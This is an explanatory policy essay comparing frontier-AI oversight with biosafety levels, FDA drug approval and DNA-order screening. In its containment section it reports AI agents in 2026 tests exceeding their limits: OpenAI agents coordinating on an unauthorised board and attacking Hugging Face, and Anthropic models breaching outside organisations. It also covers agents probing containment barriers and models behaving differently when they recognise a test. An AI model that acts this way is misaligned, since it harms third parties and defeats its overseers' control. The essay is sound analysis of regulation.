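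### Whose safety is at stake

People who work with dangerous organisms have a personal reason to follow the rules, because a biologist who skips a precaution may be the first to get infected. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing after researchers there caught it. Nine people fell ill, and the mother of one of the researchers died. The outbreak harmed people who had never entered the laboratory, but it began with the staff, as laboratory accidents with infectious organisms often do.

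AI developers rarely face that danger. When their agents broke out of tests in 2026, the victims were other organisations. The developers suffered some harm too, since OpenAI and Anthropic both halted part of their work afterwards, but a damaged reputation and a delayed product are weaker and slower deterrents than a fatal infection. An advisory biosafety manual can rely partly on its readers' wish to stay healthy, but an AI equivalent would need inspection, liability or law to give developers a motive to comply. The embedded examiners in the November proposal therefore matter more than its scale of levels.

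### What the 2026 incidents reveal about containment

The largest known failure of containment began in an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

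METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. They were not trying to gain freedom, and the test encouraged aggressive behaviour. In a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), OpenAI said that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". But nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they went beyond the test to pursue a goal that came from it.

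Anthropic disclosed its own breaches on 30 July. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a group of House members gave the two companies' incidents as their reason for forming a caucus on AI safety. According to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026), three models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model) entered the systems of three real organisations in tests going back to April. Harmful code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, so human error played a part, as it does in most laboratory accidents.

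A later case is harder to interpret. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported that a Chinese-developed Qwen model had tried to make an unauthorised connection to a server in China during testing, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). An attempted connection is much less serious than a breach, and the model may not have chosen to make it. Someone could have planted the behaviour, or ordinary software around the model could have caused it.

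These cases are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because companies do not publish how many comparable tests stayed contained. But they show a weakness in the comparison with biosafety. A virus escapes through a torn glove or a faulty filter without searching for one, so laboratory designers can add barriers and expect the combined risk to fall steeply. If two independent barriers each fail once in 100 uses, both fail together about once in 10,000.

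An AI agent can try repeatedly to get past both barriers. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If 1,200 agents each make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Real attempts are not independent, and agents that share what they learn may do even better. The barriers may also stop being independent, because an agent that has passed the first can use what it found there to get past the second.

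US government guidance now treats AI containment much as a computer security specialist would, with the AI agent as an intelligent opponent inside the system. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The agencies advise companies to design their controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The agencies also recommend a structured risk assessment before each training run or evaluation, and the ability to stop agents quickly.

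The same guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The company's own system is the source of the incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Company safety levels have mostly dealt with other dangers, by protecting model weights from theft and limiting what customers can do with released models. These measures don't stop an unreleased model from accessing outside systems during a test.

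Lawmakers can make a similar mistake. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. A biosafety rule that exempted experiments would make little sense, because exposure occurs during experiments.

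### Grading risks without a close resemblance

A defender of AI levels can concede all of these differences, because much of the case for grading does not depend on biology. Nuclear regulators grade hazards too. A company that applied its strictest safeguards to every model would waste money on harmless ones and slow useful work, while modest safeguards for every model would leave the most dangerous ones poorly protected. Grading avoids both errors if testers can at least roughly judge how dangerous each model is.

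Writing down in advance which result will trigger which safeguard also leaves a company less room to argue later, when a product is ready and the result is inconvenient. It lets outsiders compare what the company does with what it promised. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave critics a text to hold the company to, even though its thresholds were vague.

A company that writes its own safety commitment can also rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Companies would find it harder to change a public scale for commercial reasons, and Amodei's outline for legislation includes mandatory safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models. Such thresholds would bind companies in a way that their own policies do not, but would not solve the problem of measuring whether a model is safe. If the test is unreliable, a legal threshold could even do harm by officially certifying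 a dangerous model as safe.

The defence works best if the levels are provisional. Biosafety levels are trusted because decades of records on laboratory infections showed which procedures made people ill and which precautions helped. AI developers have only a few months of records. The proposal to test hazard levels against real incidents would begin to extend them, and so would the October guidance, which also defines near misses (events that did not become incidents but plausibly could have). A company could use a level based on such reports to learn which safeguards have failed before and for what kind of model. It could not yet be confident, as the staff of a level 4 laboratory more or less can, that the safeguards are strong enough for whatever they contain.

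## Should frontier AI be approved before release, as new drugs are?

Drug law applies mainly when a company wants to sell a product, a later stage than the laboratory work that biosafety levels cover. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts its evidence that the drug is safe and effective. This is the best-known example of approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a product may go on sale. Several politicians and AI researchers want something similar for frontier models.

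### How a new drug reaches patients

A company first studies a molecule in the laboratory and in animals. It then registers the molecule with the FDA as an "investigational new drug" and begins trials on people, normally in three phases. In Phase I, doctors look for basic toxicity, usually in a small group of healthy volunteers. In Phase II, they give the drug to some patients with the disease to find a workable dose and early signs of benefit. Phase III trials include far more patients, often thousands, and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

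The company then sends the FDA its trial results and manufacturing data. FDA reviewers decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. They might accept a drug that damages the liver of one patient in 1,000 if it treats a fatal cancer, but not if it treats hay fever.

After approval, the FDA collects reports of side effects, inspects factories and can demand further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. This oversight is weaker than the review before approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further.

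Congress built the US drug approval system over decades, often after disasters. A 1906 law let officials act against drugs only once they were on sale. In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that its maker had not tested for toxicity. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before sale, but a drug could still go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Congress ended that automatic route and began to require proof that drugs work in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States.

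### What makes drug approval work

Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, stress that approval regulation combines compulsory tests with a veto, and that each strengthens the other. The FDA can insist on rigorous trials because a company cannot sell the drug without them. Companies run more trials than they otherwise would because the FDA is harder to convince than their own managers. They also have a long-term reason to behave well. Patents make new drugs more profitable than old ones, so a company's future income depends on the same regulator approving its next drugs.

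The system also relies on several facts about drugs. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so doctors can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. The company states what the drug is for, so reviewers know whom to study and which benefits to weigh against the risks. Researchers can measure most outcomes because they have spent decades learning how drugs harm the liver or heart and how to detect the damage early.

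The ban on unapproved sales is enforceable too. Few companies can develop a new drug, and hospitals, universities and outside statisticians take part in the trials, so a trial is hard to run in secret. Doctors and insurers help keep unapproved drugs out of ordinary medicine. The FDA did not create all of these institutions, and a new AI regulator could not assume it would have equivalents.

### Where frontier models fit badly

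A regulator would first have to define the product. Customers can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data). They can also leave its weights unchanged and connect it to software that lets it browse the web, run programs or send email. Requiring approval for every such change would soon give the regulator more applications than it could review, but exempting them all would mean approving something different from what people use. Data from different versions would also be harder to combine, because an incident involving one version might be weak evidence about another.

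The harms of frontier AI are much less certain than those of drugs. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In the milder kind, which they take from the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. In the deeper kind, people cannot even list the events. Testers naturally concentrate on dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, financial regulators ran stress tests but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

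Some AI risks may also spread beyond the user. A drug's side effects usually affect only the patient who took it, whereas a model that helps someone write malicious code can harm people who never used the model. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that approval in one country would give limited protection if companies could develop similar models under laxer rules elsewhere. International agreement on minimum standards would therefore matter more for AI than for drugs.

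A final difference is that an AI model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. A failed drug usually goes unused, but thieves can copy a model's weights, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval for large training runs, or for the data centres where they train and store models. This would cover the period before release, but it would lose the value of drug approval, which comes from testing a finished product. Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator would be judging a plan.

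A regulator would also need to know that the training was happening. Large training runs use so much computing power that data centre operators could probably report them, though methods that need less of it might let smaller groups escape notice. Inspecting a company would then require access and staff. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI has no inspection workforce close to that size.

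The two most serious obstacles, according to Carpenter and Ezell, are enforcing the rules and the absence of the large samples and well-defined risks that drug approval relies on. They do not claim that either obstacle is permanent.

### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose testers run a model *n* times and it never fails. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *n* is large, this chance is 5% if *p* is very close to 3/*n*, and lower if *p* is higher. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

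After 30,000 test runs without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 1.2 billion uses would produce about 120,000 failures, if each use has the same chance of failing. The true number may be far lower, or zero.

Drug trials have the same limitation. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million users. Regulators accept this partly because they expect to notice the cases as they occur and can then restrict the drug. AI testers have an advantage, because running a model once costs far less than testing a drug on a patient. With 30 million runs and no failures, they could lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 10 million, or 120 failures in 1.2 billion uses.

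However, the calculation assumes that the tests resemble later use, and people who misuse a model deliberately use it differently. If one prompt in 10 million gets past a model's safeguards, a set of 30,000 randomly chosen test prompts has only a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt. A misuser whose software tries 10 million prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and may then be able to reuse it or publish it for others. The failure rate among ordinary prompts barely matters to that person. Searching for a drug's side effects, by contrast, does not make them more common.

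Testers can also search for weaknesses, and AI companies pay experts to do so. But if a team finds nothing in 1,000 hours, it has mainly learned that a similar team would probably find nothing in a similar time, because nobody has a list of all possible attacks from which to draw a random sample.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but every copy of a model has the same weights and so the same flaws. Suppose a flaw appears only after a widely used piece of software changes, and testers complete all 30,000 runs before the change. For this flaw, they have tested only one set of conditions, so the runs count as a single trial. After one clean trial, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, so the tests provide almost no information about the failure rate.

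Failures could also be more concentrated in time with AI than with drugs. If people spread the 1.2 billion uses evenly over 100 days, independent failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would come to 1,200 a day, and the company could react to the first few. But a flaw that affected every copy on the day of a software change could cause 12 million failures before anyone understood the problem. Patients on a drug all take the same molecule, but their bodies differ, so they rarely all fall ill on the same day. Evaluation awareness could weaken the bound further, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

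### What the FDA's history can still teach

Carpenter and Ezell suggest building up to approval gradually. Governments could begin with registration, incident reports and common testing methods, then add a veto over releases once they know more about which test results predict harm. Drug regulation developed in roughly this order. They also point out that European drug regulators moved towards the stricter American approach, so national differences did not lead to ever weaker rules. They acknowledge that the worst AI risks might materialise while governments are still learning, and that the damage could be hard to undo.

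The FDA also had to learn what to measure. It now often accepts surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements used in place of the outcome people care about, such as tumour growth instead of survival. An AI model's score on a hacking exercise is also a surrogate. Doctors can check a surrogate by following patients for years, and even then they disagree about whether it is reliable. AI researchers have had little time to check whether test scores predict real attacks.

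The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that studies the power of technology companies, draws a more encouraging lesson from the same history, which is that rules applied before sale can benefit companies as well as the public. American pharmacies once sold quack remedies to customers who could not tell which ones worked. Under FDA regulation, the industry came to make products that people travel to the United States to buy. The institute was summarising discussions among experts who did not try to reach a consensus, and many of them concluded that AI does not need an FDA "in that exact form".

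That benefit depends on tests that can tell good products from bad ones, and AI testers cannot yet do this reliably for catastrophic risks. But a veto can be useful before then. A regulator could refuse release until the company had shared its internal test results, secured the model weights and shown that it could detect misuse and withdraw the model. Inspectors can check each of these far more easily than overall safety. The regulator would have the FDA's power to demand evidence, but its approval would give less assurance of safety.

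### Delay and protection for large companies

Ronald Bailey attacked the comparison in *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in the libertarian magazine Reason. He wrote that a drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to a patient, and that slow approval causes more deaths than fast approval of drugs that regulators later withdraw. He also cited a concern raised by the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who supported licences, that large companies might capture the regulator and use costly rules to keep out smaller rivals.

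Alan Al-Qareh, an AI analyst, estimated in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟* that a model is out of date within six months, and argued that a review lasting years would therefore approve only obsolete products. He would prefer to make companies liable for harm and require them to buy insurance, so that insurers assess the models.

The objection about delay is strong against copying the whole drug process, but research and trials take up most of those 12 to 15 years. Most American proposals for AI allow 30 to 60 days of government review. Thirty days would be about a sixth of the six-month model life that Al-Qareh gives, which is a real delay but far shorter than a decade. His alternative also has a gap, because an insurer cannot cover catastrophic losses that exceed its reserves.

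The concern that approval rules would favor incumbents is harder to dismiss, because the rules could burden companies just below the frontier, especially those that publish their models' weights and cannot control later changes to them. The rules would shut out few start-ups at the frontier itself, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model anyway.

### How the United States debated approval in 2026

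On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government testing of AI models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies write classified benchmarks for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. The government asks developers for up to 30 days of access to such a model before they share it with selected outside partners.

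Mingyan (Iris) Liu, who wrote the federation's analysis, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the process. Drug companies, by contrast, know what the FDA will look for, and outside scientists can argue about whether it is looking for the right things.

Ten days later the government took a much harsher step. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, according to the South African news site TechCentral. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed a Fable 5 safeguard. By Anthropic's account, they had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified weaknesses and, in one case, wrote code that could exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could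 do the same.

Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article on a partisan site, dates the order to 12 June and reports that it barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic, which said it had about 90 minutes' warning, could not check its customers' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It restored access two weeks later.

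The suspension resembled the last stage of drug regulation, when the FDA takes a product off the market, but it followed no published criteria or agreed procedure. It also showed that some AI products are easier to withdraw than drugs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it everywhere within hours, whereas pharmacies and patients may keep tablets for months. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model this way.

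About a month after the suspension, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokers with industry funding and government oversight. AI companies would fund the new body, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test frontier models for cyber and biological dangers, deception and risks from autonomous action. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, every frontier model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States, though start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

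The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Tom Wheeler, a Brookings Institution fellow who once chaired the Federal Communications Commission, was less convinced. He noted in TechCentral that international financial standards bodies succeeded because companies and countries faced penalties for ignoring them. Hassabis also did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

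Amodei, whose company had just gone through the suspension, favoured a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal power to block unsafe models. The FAA certifies aircraft designs and approves major changes to them, so it has experience with one of the problems Carpenter and Ezell raise. But engineers can specify an aircraft's operating limits much more fully than a general-purpose model's.

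A published test might not have caught the Fable 5 weakness, since the Amazon researchers found it by searching, but it could have given Anthropic and the government an agreed way to judge how serious the weakness was and how quickly to fix it. Neither proposal would by itself remove the export-control powers that Lutnick used. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the government could now use those powers against any AI company that became inconvenient.

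David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, raised a related fear about the Democrats on a podcast in November, predicting that a federal AI department would withhold approval until companies suppressed opinions it disliked. His prediction is speculation, but a model that answers questions on every subject gives officials more opportunities to interfere than a drug does. A law could reduce the danger by listing the hazards that justify a refusal and letting companies appeal. Before the election, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court.

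Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, made the most direct comparison with drugs. In October, Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quoted him as saying that a company must do about $1 billion worth of work to convince the FDA, and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI". In November, he called for an international authority that would weigh a model's expected benefits against its possible harms, according to Libnanews' *AI*. Hinton's main point, that the company should have to prove its case, applies easily to AI, but it is much less clear what evidence would prove it.

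### What was in force by December 2026

In early December 2026, no American law required a company to get approval before releasing an AI model. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had said that "there will not be an FDA for AI", and the June executive order left testing voluntary.

Oversight may be stricter in practice than in the text. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, based on two unnamed sources, that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, nevertheless called the arrangement "de facto" licensing. By 13 October the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not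 tell which models it covered.

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is also voluntary. The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Article 55 of the European Union's AI law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, but it does not make them wait for a regulator's approval.

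Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. MeriTalk describes a fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, which would give the NSA the main role.

| Bill | Who would test models | How the government could stop a release |
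|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse a licence, which every advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, within 30 days or at most 60 | Require changes before release, unless the NSA misses its deadline |

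The MONITOR Act is closest to drug approval. The SAFE AI Act does more about risks that arise before release, because evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. The American AI Security Act would let a company release its model if the government failed to finish the review in time, much as drug companies could release new drugs before 1962. That protects companies from an idle regulator, but an understaffed regulator would approve models by default.

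Approval rules would take time to come into force even if Congress voted quickly. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Al-Qareh is right about how fast models become obsolete, companies would release about three generations of them in that time.

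## Do controls on pathogens and DNA orders show how to limit access to dangerous AI?

Approval rules determine whether a product can be sold. A government can also allow access to something hazardous but restrict who gets it, as many do with dangerous pathogens and increasingly with made-to-order DNA. People who want similar limits on AI draw on the fact that the public has to get these materials through a few suppliers. If those suppliers check their customers, governments don't have to monitor everyone else.

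### How biologists control access

American controls on pathogens are based on the Federal Select Agent Program's list of "select agents", which are organisms and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, such as anthrax bacteria, the smallpox virus and ricin. The list had 67 entries in 2020, according to an archived page from the program, and officials review it at least every two years. A laboratory must register before holding a select agent, the FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access, and the program must authorise each transfer in advance. At the end of 2024, the program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people. The FBI's checks that year identified 18 people whom the law barred from access.

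These rules control existing samples, but synthetic DNA offers a way around them. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook in New York made infectious poliovirus without any live virus to start from, using published sequence data and DNA fragments that anyone could buy. Making the genome cost $300,000. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

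Some DNA companies therefore began to screen their orders. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reviews the history of this practice. Screening software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known organisms. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters and can start at any of three positions on either strand, so the software also translates the order into protein in all six possible ways and compares the results. If the closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin, a human expert reviews the order.

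The company also checks the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* reports that recent standards agree on a tiered approach. Every customer must prove their identity, but only those ordering a "sequence of concern", which could help someone build a dangerous agent, must show a legitimate use for it. The company should refuse suspicious orders and report them where appropriate. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that the government is responsible for finding out whether a criminal is behind a suspicious order.

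Checking sequences works fairly well for known hazards. When NIST, the US standards agency, sent blinded test sets to the developers of screening tools, every tool detected more than 95% of the sequences of concern, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. Checking customers is slower and costs more. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer and AI-assisted review cost $1.18.

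The larger weakness is that companies could choose not to screen. In 2006, a Guardian reporter using an invented company name had a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. Almost 20 years later, IFP's researchers had a short fragment of the Ebola genome shipped to a shared office without being asked any questions. Screening costs a company money, while the benefit goes to society as a whole, and nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

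### US screening rules in December 2026

The US government published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. The Biden administration then moved to make screening a condition of federal research money, but in May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that stopped this and required a replacement. The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy applies to anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research. They will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with a NIST-verified tool, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight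 years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said it would make misuse harder, but that an attacker could order fragments shorter than 50 letters from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back but doesn't require them to. NIST also lacks enough money for the large amount of work it has been given.

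The rules do not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal research money. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would cover them by directing the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen orders, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Congress has not passed a law, though the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

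### How much does one careless supplier matter?

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat screening for everyone. IFP disagrees. It counts about 200 providers of gene-length DNA worldwide, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States, and thinks screening by about 80% of the 200 would substantially reduce the risk.

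Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders and that screening catches 90% of dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a supplier at random gets caught 72% of the time. If the attack needs three separate orders, each placed with a random supplier, the chance that all three go through is 0.28 cubed, or about 2%. But an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can place all three orders with them and avoid screening.

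The disagreement is therefore mostly about what attackers know. IFP opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, because it wants attackers to be unsure which ones do. The November policy partly works against this, because researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker can look for one that doesn't screen among the rest. Some uncertified suppliers will screen anyway, so the attacker still risks ordering from one that does.

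### The AI counterparts

Much like a DNA supplier, a company that runs a model on its own servers can see who is asking and what they are asking for, and it can refuse. OpenAI restricted both requests and users when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

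But a prompt is weaker evidence of danger than a DNA sequence. An order for part of the smallpox genome is a warning sign whoever places it, whereas a request to find flaws in a piece of code could come from the code's owner or from a thief. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June was about a request of this kind. AI companies therefore have to rely more on checking the customer, and they are not well prepared to do so, as Anthropic found that month when it could not check its users' citizenship. Even a thorough check has limits, because a malicious buyer may work inside a legitimate institution, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes.

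Esvelt's worry about short fragments also has an AI equivalent, because a user can split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and spread them across several companies' chatbots. In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would look for related DNA orders across suppliers. A clearinghouse for AI prompts could catch some of these users, but it would be far more intrusive, since people tell chatbots about their health, work and families.

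Cloud computing companies usually know less about what their customers are doing than DNA suppliers do. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that these companies verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, much as banks verify account holders. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. A cloud company under such rules resembles a DNA supplier that knows the buyer's name and the length of the order but not the sequence. It could notice someone training a frontier model, but not someone using a rented chip to write malicious code.

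Protecting model weights is most like following the rules for registered laboratories, which must control who enters and account for what they hold. Weights are harder to protect because a thief can take them without entering the building. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identified 38 ways to steal them. An inventory can miss either kind of theft, since a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, or take a trace of bacteria and grow a new culture from it.

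### Published weights

Some parts of AI have fewer suppliers than DNA does. Only a handful of companies offer frontier models, while about 200 make gene-length DNA. The most advanced chips all depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

The analogy fails once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download them, remove the safeguards with some further training and run the model where no supplier sees the prompts. A benchtop DNA machine also moves production out of the supplier's sight, but its manufacturer can build in a lock or buy back old machines so that customers no longer have them. A developer can't recover published weights this way, because it can't know how many copies remain. IFP's argument for partial coverage also fails here, because everyone knows which weights are public and a single download is enough to get the model.

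Restricting the best closed models therefore delays access to dangerous AI, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly open models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that models with published weights trailed the best models by about three months on average. The gap may have been wider in late 2026. On a capability index run by the company Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September, while Xiaomi reported a score of 46 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open model. These scores do not convert directly into months, but the strongest open models are Chinese, so Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months for the Chinese lag is a rough upper limit. The lag in a particular dangerous skill may also differ from the lag on general indexes.

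A few months of early access can let computer security defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool. It helps less against a new disease, because developing a vaccine and getting it to billions of people takes much longer.

DNA companies can still limit biological misuse after a model's weights are published. A person who gets a pathogen's design from an open model still needs DNA, and a company can refuse the order no matter which model produced the design. This is a direct safeguard against AI misuse, so the case for it doesn't depend on AI resembling biotechnology. It doesn't carry over to cyberattacks, because they have no comparable physical step.

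### Manheim's objections

David Manheim, a researcher who works on both biological and AI risk, argued in 2024 that the differences between the two risks matter more than the similarities. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and have been studied extensively. AI could also do harm through computer networks, infrastructure, markets and political institutions, few of which evolved or were designed to resist attack.

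This objection weakens the comparison with DNA screening in particular. A DNA company can match orders against a list because biologists know many of the dangerous organisms. A general-purpose model has too many uses for such a list. But biology policy is also moving away from lists. In July 2026 the US government replaced its mainly list-based policy on high-risk research with one based on what an experiment might produce, whatever the organism, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

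Manheim also described countermeasures against disease as mature and those for AI as limited and mostly theoretical. This is true of public health as a whole, which has vaccines, surveillance and a treaty against biological weapons, but less true of engineered pathogens. IFP counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, and poor countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of COVID-19 vaccine.

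Manheim's third contrast is the most out of date. He wrote that nobody knew which AI incidents to report, that no organisation existed to receive the reports and that no rule required developers to follow safety standards. The European Union's AI law now requires reports of serious incidents, and California has required large developers to report critical ones to a state office since January 2026. The October guidance on containment adds voluntary definitions. Manheim also observed that no international law bans the development of dangerous AI systems, which is still true.

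He does accept narrow comparisons, such as the lesson from COVID-19 that it is worth acting early against something that grows exponentially, and he thinks comparison can help analysis if people keep its limits in mind. He opposes the general claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. His objection does not defeat the case for customer screening where a supplier can see who is asking and for what, because that case depends on the supplier's position and not on any likeness between a model and a pathogen.

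### Contagion and copying

A leaked model resembles a virus in that each copy can produce more, but different things limit their spread. Suppose each infected person would infect *R*₀ others, on average, if nobody were immune. When a fraction *v* of the population is immune, each infected person infects about *R*₀(1 − *v*) others, and the outbreak shrinks once this number falls below 1. If *R*₀ is 3, that happens when more than two-thirds of people are immune. An epidemic helps to create this immunity, because many people who recover are protected for a while.

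Copying a file uses up nothing comparable. A model with a trillion parameters (learned numbers), stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes. If everyone with a copy passed it to one new person in each such period, a single copy would become 1,024 within a day. Vaccination often both protects people and slows the spread of a pathogen. Software updates can protect computers from attacks that the model helps people carry out, but they don't slow the spread of the model.

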